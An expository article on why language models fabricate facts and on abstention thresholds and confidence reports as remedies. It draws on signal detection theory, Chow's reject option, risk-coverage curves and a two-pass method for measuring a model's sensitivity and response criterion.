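# Abstention thresholds and confidence reports as a remedy for fabrication by language models

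## Fabrication, abstention and signal detection theory

Language models sometimes answer a question with a made-up fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, as the initials belong to the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots answered "I don't know" or asked for more context.

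Each of these answers is a *fabrication*, which is a specific, plausible and false statement given as fact. The usual word in the literature is "hallucination". The chatbots could instead have chosen *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". One proposed remedy for fabrication is to have a model abstain unless its confidence is above a set level. A related proposal is to have the model attach a *confidence report* to each answer, stating in words or as a number how likely the answer is to be right.

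Abstention thresholds and confidence reports both require a detectable difference between a model's likely right and likely wrong answers. It is easy to confuse how large that difference is with how readily the model should answer given that difference. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, treats these two questions separately.

### Why training leaves gaps

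In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Some of that text follows patterns and some of it doesn't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the difference with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled photos, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, no algorithm will do well on a new photo, because a pet's birthday has nothing to do with how it looks in a picture. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but they can't use patterns to work out the birthday of a person who appears in a single obituary.

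Estimates of how often a model will fabricate facts of the second kind rest on a statistical result by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. After many draws from a population of unknown variety, the chance that the next draw is something new is roughly the share of draws so far whose result appeared exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday statements in a body of text occur only once, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will concern birthdays that were not in the original text.

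Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this into a lower bound on fabrication. The argument goes roughly as follows. A model that imitates its training text well will state unfamiliar birthdays about as often as real text does, so about 20% of the time. But the training text gives the model no way to pick the right date for an unfamiliar person out of the 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false. In general:

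fabrication rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − (small terms)

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as plausible falsehoods outnumber truths. Kalai and Vempala's version covered a model generating text with no prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to training text that contains many abstentions. They also proved that the bound is close to the best possible, since some calibrated model reaches about that rate. Every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the bound for capitals is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

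The bound assumes that the model is calibrated. *Calibration* ordinarily means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Here it means that the statements a model generates with a given probability appear about as often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards this. If a model gave too much probability to some group of statements, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change.

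Experiments give the formula some support. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models that predict each word from the one before. They used 10,000 film records and varied how often the records repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Perfect calibration would have given twice that rise, but miscalibration also increased, which the formula allows for.

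The miscalibration term seems to offer a way to reduce fabrication, and Miao and Kearns tried to use it. They trained a small modern model on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage. Fabrication fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models the reduction was only 8–10%, and it appeared only when the repetition came early. Not every departure from calibration will reduce fabrication, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model which produces statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, fabricate whether or not it is calibrated. The repetition probably worked because it drew the model back towards statements it had already learned well, which is also Miao and Kearns's explanation.

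All these proofs assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen. The bound also doesn't explain some well-known fabrications. Models have often made up references, even though titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the limits of neural networks in storing facts, which is a different problem from missing data.

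The bound applies to the pretrained model. A model that completed every prompt with "I don't know" would never fabricate, but it would be useless as a predictor of text and therefore badly miscalibrated, so the bound would not restrict it. Later training can move a model partway toward this behavior, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that fabrication is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists after later training largely because most evaluations give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

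Abstaining on everything is easy. The hard part is abstaining on the questions the model would get wrong while still answering the others.

### Signal detection theory

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) introduces the theory with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, then sees them mixed with 25 new ones and has to call each face "old" or "new". Every face feels familiar to some degree. Old faces feel more familiar on average, but there is noise. A new face may seem familiar, and an old one may feel barely familiar because the person wasn't paying attention when it was first shown. A plot of how often each level of familiarity occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for old faces further to the right.

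Because the curves overlap, no rule gets every face right. The person has to choose a level of familiarity, called the *response criterion*, and call every face above it "old". An old face above the criterion is a *hit*, and a new face above it is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of old faces called "old", and the false-alarm rate is the share of new faces called "old".

The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

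d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and likewise z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) about 2. A second formula locates the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c = 0 is the point midway between the peaks. Positive values mean a strict criterion, with few "old" responses, and negative values mean a lenient one.

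In Wixted's example, two people take the test. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones "old". The second recognises 98% of the old faces but calls half of the new ones "old". Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories separate old faces from new equally well. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, because the second is much readier to say "old" (c is about −1, against 0 for the first).

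If d′ stays at 2 and only the criterion moves, a lenient setting gives 98% hits and 50% false alarms, the midpoint gives 84% and 16%, and a correspondingly strict setting gives 50% and 2%. With false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical one, these points lie on a single curve, the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Changing the criterion moves a person along the curve, while better sensitivity puts them on a different curve that bows further towards the corner where every old face is a hit and there are no false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUROC, also measures sensitivity. It is 0.5 when the evidence is worthless and 1 when it separates the two groups perfectly.

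### A model's own answer as the signal

To apply this to question answering, we have to decide what corresponds to the old face. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, used a suitable mapping in a study of exams where students may skip questions and lose points for errors. The test-taker first comes up with a candidate answer to each question. The "signal" is that this candidate is right, and the response is to give the answer or withhold it.

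| | Answer given | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answer is right** | Hit | Miss (a right answer lost) |
| **Candidate answer is wrong** | False alarm (a fabrication) | Correct rejection |

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) defines the two rates in much the same way for a language model that replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knows the answer to a question. A "Yes" is a hit if the model's separately given answer is right, and a false alarm if it is wrong. Sensitivity here measures only how well the available evidence separates the model's right candidate answers from its wrong ones. Knowledge, the share of questions the model would get right if it had to answer all of them, is separate from both sensitivity and the criterion, so a model can have a lot of knowledge and little sensitivity, or the reverse.

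The false-alarm rate is the share of questions a model answers out of those it would get wrong. The fabrication rate over all questions also depends on how many the model would get wrong, so a knowledgeable model can have a high false-alarm rate and still fabricate rarely.

There are two ways to reduce a model's fabrications without changing what it knows. For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas above.

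| | d′ | c | Right answers given | Fabrications | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | any | none | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 415 | 123 | 462 |
| Stricter criterion | 1 | 1 | 185 | 27 | 788 |
| Better sensitivity | 2 | 0.5 | 415 | 27 | 558 |

Both changes to the starting point reduce fabrications from 123 to 27. Better sensitivity does this without losing any right answers, while the stricter criterion loses 230 of them, more than half, to prevent 96 fabrications. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which these figures don't measure. In practice, a stricter criterion is often the option available, because anyone can set one with a line of instructions, whereas better sensitivity requires better evidence.

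People face this tradeoff too. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) found that when people are free to withhold answers, they report their memories much more accurately but generally give fewer correct answers.

Kalai and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. The two models' factual knowledge is about equal, even though o4-mini answered more questions correctly. When the researchers added an instruction to make a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

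These figures allow an estimate of GPT-5-mini's sensitivity, though only a rough one, because the model may come up with different candidate answers on different runs. When left to decide whether to answer, it gave 16.0 of the 21.8 percentage points of right answers it could produce, a hit rate of about 73%. It also gave 20.8 of the remaining 78.2 points of wrong answers, a false-alarm rate of about 27%. That makes d′ about 1.25, with the criterion almost exactly at the midpoint. The same calculation doesn't work for o4-mini, which answers so many questions that its results show very little about how well it could have chosen between them. The difference in fabrications between the two models might therefore be due entirely to the criterion.

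A newer model can differ from its predecessor in sensitivity, criterion or both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports both measures for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than answer questions and should sometimes refrain from acting. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, sensitivity barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion shifted clearly towards acting. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the criterion also shifted towards acting, but sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78. A count of mistaken actions would mix the two changes. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that accuracy scores in general have the same problem, because a wrong answer may come from missing knowledge or from too low a threshold for asserting things, and a single score does not distinguish between them.

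The theory fits language models only approximately. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small open models on trivia questions, using the average log-probability a model gave to the words of its own answer as the evidence. The bell curves for right and wrong answers had unequal widths in all 42 conditions, although the simple formula for d′ assumes equal widths. AUROC does not require equal widths, which is one reason it is so common in this field. Cacioli also tried to move the criterion by changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Temperature proved a poor substitute for a threshold, because raising it changed the answers themselves and moved the measured sensitivity as well as the criterion. One model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59.2% at the lowest setting to 33.6% at the highest.

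Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, raised a deeper objection. If something makes a human witness more confident in every memory, including the wrong ones, the witness will volunteer more wrong answers. The standard formulas then indicate a more lenient criterion, although the witness still requires as much confidence as before and has only become overconfident. Goldsmith's preferred method collects a confidence rating for every candidate answer and finds the rating above which people volunteer answers. Philip Higham, who defends the signal detection measures, replies that people may just be using the rating scale differently. The data alone cannot rule out either concern, whichever method is used. For a language model, a rise in false alarms may reflect either a more lenient criterion or inflated confidence, and confidence reports are needed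 to begin to distinguish them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be judged on calibration and discrimination, and they can be good on one but poor on the other. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, usually measured by AUROC. It is the same as sensitivity in signal detection theory, with the confidence report as the evidence.

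A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing which questions to answer. Any threshold lets through either all of its answers or none. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses constant confidence of this sort to argue that calibration is not enough, and Kalai and Vempala make the same point with a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

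A second model also gets 60 right, but it reports 90% confidence in fifty of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% in the other fifty, of which 15 are right. This model is perfectly calibrated too. If a threshold restricts it to the 90% group, it gives 45 right answers and 5 fabrications. Fifty answers picked at random from the first model would contain about 30 right and 20 wrong. The AUROC is 0.81 for the second model and 0.5 for the first.

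Suppose the second model reported 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 30%, with everything else unchanged. The ranking is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.81, but the calibration is terrible. An operator who sets the threshold at 75%, expecting to stop answers that are less than 75% likely to be right, will stop none. This fault is fairly easy to repair. Given enough questions with known answers, the operator can find that the answers this model labels 95% are right 30% of the time, and relabel them. Relabelling can't help the first model, because its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

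Calibration error is therefore a poor measure of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always answered wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, would have no calibration error. In Cacioli's less extreme example from real models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a slightly lower calibration error than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral had the higher sensitivity on a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concludes that Mistral is the better discriminator and only needs a stricter criterion. That conclusion seems premature, because Llama has the higher AUROC (0.773 against 0.713) and Mistral's d′ fell considerably when Cacioli grouped the data differently. Calibration error is still a poor measure of fabrication, but which model ranks higher on sensitivity can depend on the measure chosen.

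Discrimination determines how much a model gains from abstaining. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared models by how much information their confidence carried about whether their answers were right. Models whose confidence carried more information gained more accuracy by answering only the half of the questions they were most confident about (rank correlation 0.80). A model's accuracy on that half still depended mainly on its accuracy before abstaining.

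## Setting the threshold from the cost of an error

The stricter criterion in the earlier example prevented 96 fabrications but lost 230 right answers. If we assign a number to how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, we can use simple algebra to work out whether that trade is worthwhile and which threshold is best.

### The rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the *error penalty*. If a candidate answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

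p − (1 − p) × L

This beats the 0 points for abstaining whenever

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *correctness threshold*, written t.

| Error penalty L | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness threshold t | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the model loses nothing by guessing, so it should always answer. At a penalty of L = 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. A threshold of 99% makes sense only if one wrong answer does as much harm as 99 right ones do good.

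Abstaining is rarely worth exactly nothing, though. If it earns A points, answering pays when p − (1 − p) × L > A, which gives

p > (A + L)/(1 + L)

A is positive if, for example, an unanswered question goes to a person who will probably answer it properly, and negative if silence does harm. With L = 3, an A of 0.5 raises the threshold from 75% to 87.5%, and an A of −1 lowers it to 50%. At A = −3, silence is as bad as a wrong answer, so the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

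A benchmark can set the same abstention threshold by penalizing errors or by rewarding abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of L for an error has the same strategic effect as no penalty and an abstention reward of L/(1 + L). For example, giving 75% credit for "I don't know" is equivalent to deducting three points for an error. They mostly use the credit version because its incentive is simpler to understand.

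### Chow's reject option

The rule comes from work on machines that read cheques and other business documents. C. K. Chow set it out and proved it in 1957, while at the Burroughs Corporation, and worked out its consequences in 1970. Later authors often trace the idea to the 1970 paper instead, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

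Chow's machine scanned a printed character and either named it or rejected it. Rejected items went to a second scan or to inspection by hand. Chow assigned one cost to a correct reading, another to a rejection and a third to an error. If these costs are the same for every character, the machine should reject whenever the probability of the likeliest character falls below

(cost of error − cost of rejection)/(cost of error − cost of correct reading)

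With costs of L for an error, −A for an abstention and −1 for a correct answer, the threshold is (A + L)/(1 + L). Chow also proved that if the probabilities are right, no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

Chow's 1970 paper states the threshold as a limit on the probability of error, so a correctness threshold of 75% corresponds to a limit of 25%. The share of items the machine misreads can never exceed this limit. The limit is also the share of errors among the answers newly rejected when the correctness threshold rises slightly. At 75%, every 100 new abstentions remove about 25 wrong answers and 75 right ones, while at 90% they remove about 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones. This is why, as Chow remarked, removing the last few errors generally takes excessive rejection.

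Chow also presented a result described as somewhat unexpected, that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds without checking any answers. The rejection rates show how many answers fall at each level of probability, and a hundred answers that each have an 80% chance of being right should contain about 20 errors. The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities. Chow suggested quickly checking a designer's assumptions by comparing the tradeoff curve they predict with the curve measured on real data.

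### From a probability to a criterion

In signal detection theory, the threshold on p corresponds to a criterion on the evidence. For example, a model might have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all. If zero on the evidence scale is set at the peak of the curve for wrong candidate answers, the curve for right ones peaks at 1.5.

The condition p > L/(1 + L) is the same as saying that the odds of being right must exceed L. Before looking at the evidence, those odds are 600 to 400. The evidence multiplies them by the height of the "right" curve at that point divided by the height of the "wrong" curve. Answering therefore pays when the ratio of heights exceeds

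β = L × P(wrong)/P(right)

For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the ratio at a point x is d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln(β) and solving for x gives the best criterion:

x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the peaks, so the second is the quantity c from the earlier formulas. The best criterion lies where the two curves cross after each is scaled by how common its cases are and how much they matter. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses this condition to judge how close animals come to the best criterion.

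At L = 3, β is 3 × 400/600 = 2, and the criterion is 0.75 + 0.69/1.5, or about 1.21. About 61% of the "right" curve and 11% of the "wrong" curve lie above that point, so the model gives 368 right answers and 45 fabrications. The table gives the same calculation for other penalties, and for a model with the same knowledge but much weaker evidence. Scores use the unrounded counts.

| d′ | L | Criterion | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy among answers | Score |
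|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | none | 600 | 400 | 100% | 60% | 600 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 508 | 126 | 63% | 80% | 381 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.21 | 368 | 45 | 41% | 89% | 233 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 1.94 | 197 | 10 | 21% | 95% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.64 | 77 | 20 | 10% | 79% | 16 |

Errors carry a different penalty in each row, so the falling scores don't mean that stricter settings are worse. The fair comparison is with answering every question, which would score 200 at L = 1, −600 at L = 3 and −3,000 at L = 9.

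Accuracy among the answers a model gives is always higher than the threshold, because the threshold is the minimum confidence for answering and most answers exceed it. An operator who wants about 90% of answers to be right would set this model's threshold near 75%. Raising it to 90% would prevent another 35 fabrications but lose another 171 right answers.

As the penalty L rises, the share of added abstentions that prevent a fabrication falls quickly. Going from no penalty to L = 1 adds 366 abstentions, and three quarters of them prevent a fabrication. The share drops to 37% for the abstentions added between L = 1 and L = 3, and to 17% for those added between L = 3 and L = 9.

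The last row shows how much depends on sensitivity. The model has the same knowledge as before and uses the best possible rule, but it answers only one question in ten and scores 16, barely better than abstaining on every question. The accuracy column shows little of this difference, since 79% doesn't look much worse than 89%.

The best criterion depends on the goal. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives separate criteria for maximizing accuracy, reward, calibration and the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate. People often choose a threshold by finding the point on the ROC curve where that difference is largest. When the two distributions have equal width, this point is the midpoint between them, where β = 1. Anyone who uses this method is also choosing an error penalty, perhaps without noticing. For the model in the example, the penalty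 is L = 1.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 60%.

The formula for x assumes bell curves of equal width, but Cacioli found unequal widths in every condition tested. When the widths differ, the two scaled curves can cross twice, so a single cut-off on the raw evidence may not be the best rule. The threshold on p doesn't depend on the shape of the curves, so it is safer to convert the evidence into a probability and apply the threshold to that.

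### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers who study *selective prediction*, in which a system may decline to answer, usually plot the tradeoff as a *risk-coverage curve*. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) draws the curve by moving a confidence cut-off from 0 to 1 and recording both figures at each setting. For the model with a d′ of 1.5, selective risk falls from 40% at full coverage to 20% at 63% coverage, 11% at 41% coverage and 5% at 21% coverage.

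The threshold rule can be read off the same two quantities. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the average utility per question as

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

This is the score from the table, rescaled to give 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. It is positive only if the model's accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold.

Comparing two systems at different coverages can mislead. At L = 3, the two models in the table have risks of 11% and 21%, but the weaker one answers less than a quarter as many questions. If it had to answer 41% of the questions, as the stronger one does, its risk would be 29% and its score about −65. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing risk at matched coverage. Matching coverage matters most when one method trains the model to abstain, because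 such a model gives a single pair of risk and coverage values rather than a curve.

The choice of confidence score can greatly affect how many questions a model can answer within a given error limit. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the average log-probability of an answer with a score obtained by having the model verify its own answer. It tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At 80% coverage, self-verification reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. With errors limited to 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on where the threshold is set. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, self-verification reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a third score, the summed log-probability, reached 37.5%.

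The area under the risk-coverage curve is a common summary, and lower is better. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains that this area is the expected risk when coverage is picked at random. Operators need a particular coverage, so the risk at that coverage is more informative. For this reason, *Knowing When Not to Answer* also reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

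Franc and colleagues also consider operators who can't say what an error costs. These operators could instead set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system answers when the chance of error is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and if necessary chooses at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) approaches this problem with conformal methods, which choose the cut-off so that the risk limit comes with a statistical guarantee.

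An accuracy target still implies a value of L. For the model with a d′ of 1.5, requiring 95% of answers to be right is equivalent to setting L to 9. For the model with a d′ of 0.5, the same target would leave about one answer per million questions, assuming that the bell curves hold that far out. Anyone setting a target should therefore check what share of questions the model would still answer.

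### Where the penalty comes from

The most direct way to find L is to ask the people who bear the consequences how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. Their answer depends heavily on what the model is being asked. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating the limit is worse than making small mistakes while helping a student. Chow had the same difficulty with printed numerals, since misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. A single penalty for a general-purpose chatbot is therefore a crude average. OpenAI's specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers, so the ranking is compatible with any threshold above 0% and below 100%.

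The penalty is lower when users can easily check answers. Suppose an unnoticed error carries a penalty of 9 points, but users catch two thirds of errors before any harm follows. The average penalty for an error is then 3, and the threshold falls from 90% to 75%. However, checking takes effort, and users have to check right answers too. If that effort subtracts 0.2 points per answer, answering is better than abstaining when p > (3 + 0.2)/(1 + 3), or 80%. Subtracting 0.2 for checking has the same effect in the formula as adding a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, because an abstention leaves nothing to check.

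The value of an abstention depends on what happens next. If the question goes to an employee who settles it at a net value of 0.6 points, then with L = 3 the threshold is 90%. For a traveller with a minute left to find the right platform, an abstention may be nearly as bad as a wrong answer, and a guess with a 50% chance of being right may be well worth having. With A = −1 and L = 3, the threshold is 50%, the same as with L = 1 and no penalty for abstaining, so the model in the example should give 508 right and 126 wrong answers. Its score, including the penalty for abstaining, would be −237, compared with −354 if the operator ignored that penalty when setting the threshold and kept it at 75%.

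Using one value, A, for every abstention is a simplification, because abstaining has two possible payoffs, depending on whether the withheld answer was right. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes a similar choice, in which someone looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. The decision has four payoffs: cycling on a dry day and driving in the rain have benefits, while cycling in the rain and driving on a dry day have costs. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) sets its risk level from the utility of a *correct* abstention, one that withholds a wrong answer. A single A is often adequate for deployment because users usually can't tell the two kinds of abstention apart. An evaluator can separate them by also making the model answer every question.

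Users also disagree about how much to penalize a wrong answer. Suppose half of them have an L of 1 and the other half an L of 9, and both groups value a right answer equally. The best shared threshold is 83%, based on the average penalty of 5. The model then gives 287 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which scores 263 points for the first group and 71 for the second. Separate thresholds would give them 381 and 104. Using the first group's threshold for everyone would lower the second group's score to −629. A confidence report lets each user apply a personal threshold to the same answer, so no shared threshold is needed, but this works only if the reported number can be trusted.

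### When the stated probability is wrong

Everything so far assumes that p is the true chance of being right, but a real system has only an estimate, and any error in the estimate moves the criterion. Suppose the model with a d′ of 1.5 ranks its answers as well as before but is overconfident, so answers it labels 75% are right only half the time. An operator who sets the threshold at 75% for L = 3 then gets the behavior that suits L = 1, with 508 right answers, 126 wrong ones, and a score of 129 instead of 233. If the model is instead underconfident, and its "75%" answers are right 90% of the time, it gives only 197 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and scores 166.

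Overconfidence does more damage as the penalty grows. At L = 9, the model scores −38 if answers labelled 90% are actually right 75% of the time, and −629 if they are right half the time. Setting the threshold too high can lose at most the 104 points available, since a model that always abstains scores 0. When the penalty is large and the probabilities are doubtful, it is better to set the threshold too high than too low.

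Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on SimpleQA in February 2026, stating the scoring in the question. All four scored below zero at both L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Fewer than 75% of their answers must have been right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but the scores are also consistent with the models judging their chances correctly and then failing to apply the threshold.

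Relabelling the confidence scores corrects a distortion that is the same for every subject, but not one that varies by subject. If answers given 75% confidence are right 90% of the time in geography and 50% of the time in biography, a single threshold withholds good geography answers and lets through bad biographical ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Separate thresholds did better in its tests on remote-sensing images. For a language model, the classes might be subjects or types of question, and each would need enough questions with known answers to set its threshold.

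## Measuring a model's sensitivity and its readiness to answer

The calculations above took d′ as given, but in practice an evaluator has to measure it. Abstentions make this difficult because they don't show whether the model's answer would have been right. The evaluator can solve the problem by asking every question twice, once without the option to abstain and once with it.

### Two passes over the same questions

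The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a *forced-answer pass*, in which the model has to answer every question, even if it is guessing. Mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Run a *free-answer pass* on the same questions, in fresh conversations, with the option to say "I don't know". Record whether the model answers.
3. Match the two passes question by question and count the four combinations.
4. Work out the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and from them d′ and c.

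With 1,000 questions, the (invented) counts might look like this:

| | Answers in the free pass | Abstains in the free pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in the forced pass** | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| **Wrong in the forced pass** | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The hit rate is 480/600, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 120/400, or 30%. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16, a slightly lenient criterion.

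Suppose the operator then adds a line telling the model to answer only when it is sure. In a new free-answer pass, the model answers 330 of the 600 questions and 40 of the 400, which gives a d′ of 1.41 and a c of 0.58. Fabrications have fallen by two thirds, almost entirely because the model is using a stricter criterion. The 95% margin of error on each d′ is about 0.2, so 1.37 and 1.41 are effectively the same. With only 100 questions, the margin would be more than 0.5, which is too wide to separate most models.

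The design comes from Koriat and Goldsmith's work on human memory. In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test. Some wrote in their answers and others chose from five options. They first answered every question and rated the chance that each answer was right. Then they took the test again for money and could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel and a skipped question earned nothing. A wrong answer cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other, although nobody had to pay a net loss. These are error penalties of L = 1 and L = 10, so the best confidence thresholds for answering are 50% and 91%.

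Students who wrote in their answers got 47% of the questions right when they had to answer them all. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right at the low penalty and 88% at the high one, but both groups correctly answered only about 38% of all the questions. The high-penalty group knew more to begin with. After adjusting for that and combining both test formats, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the higher penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

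For written answers, the option to skip raised accuracy by 64% but reduced the number of right answers by 19%. The higher penalty then raised accuracy by only another 12% and reduced the number of right answers by a further 10%. Chow found the same pattern of diminishing returns for machines reading print.

Koriat and Goldsmith also estimated each student's threshold by finding the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. These thresholds accounted for 92% of the decisions. The average threshold was 61% at the low penalty (L = 1) and 84% at the high one (L = 10). The students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, so they were too strict at the low penalty and too lenient at the high one.

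A second experiment, with 30 students, shows that the option to abstain can be nearly worthless. Some of its questions were misleading, such as one about the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. When students had to answer, they got 12% of the misleading questions right and 11% of a set of ordinary questions. The option to skip raised accuracy to 63% on the ordinary questions but only to 21% on the misleading ones, which is low enough to lose money when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. Students used similar thresholds for both kinds of question, but on the misleading ones their confidence had very little to do with whether they were right. An evaluator should therefore measure d′ on the kind of question the model will face, because a value from ordinary trivia may be far too high for questions that invite a common mistake.

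### An ROC curve from confidence reports

The two passes give a single point on the ROC curve. If the model also reports its confidence in the forced-answer pass, an evaluator can get several points, by treating each confidence level as a possible criterion. The 1,000 answers from the example might divide like this:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | Hit rate at this cut-off | False-alarm rate at this cut-off |
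|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 240 | 20 | 92% | 40% | 5% |
| 70–89% | 120 | 32 | 79% | 60% | 13% |
| 50–69% | 120 | 68 | 64% | 80% | 30% |
| 30–49% | 72 | 88 | 45% | 92% | 52% |
| 0–29% | 48 | 192 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns add up all the answers at that level and above. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives an AUROC of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, counting ties as half.

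The third row matches the original free-answer pass, with 80% hits and 30% false alarms, so the model acts as if its threshold were about 50%. This comparison can also settle whether Kalai and colleagues' models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9 because they were overconfident or because they failed to apply the threshold. Overconfident models would often be wrong at high confidence levels, while models that failed to apply the threshold would answer questions they had rated below it.

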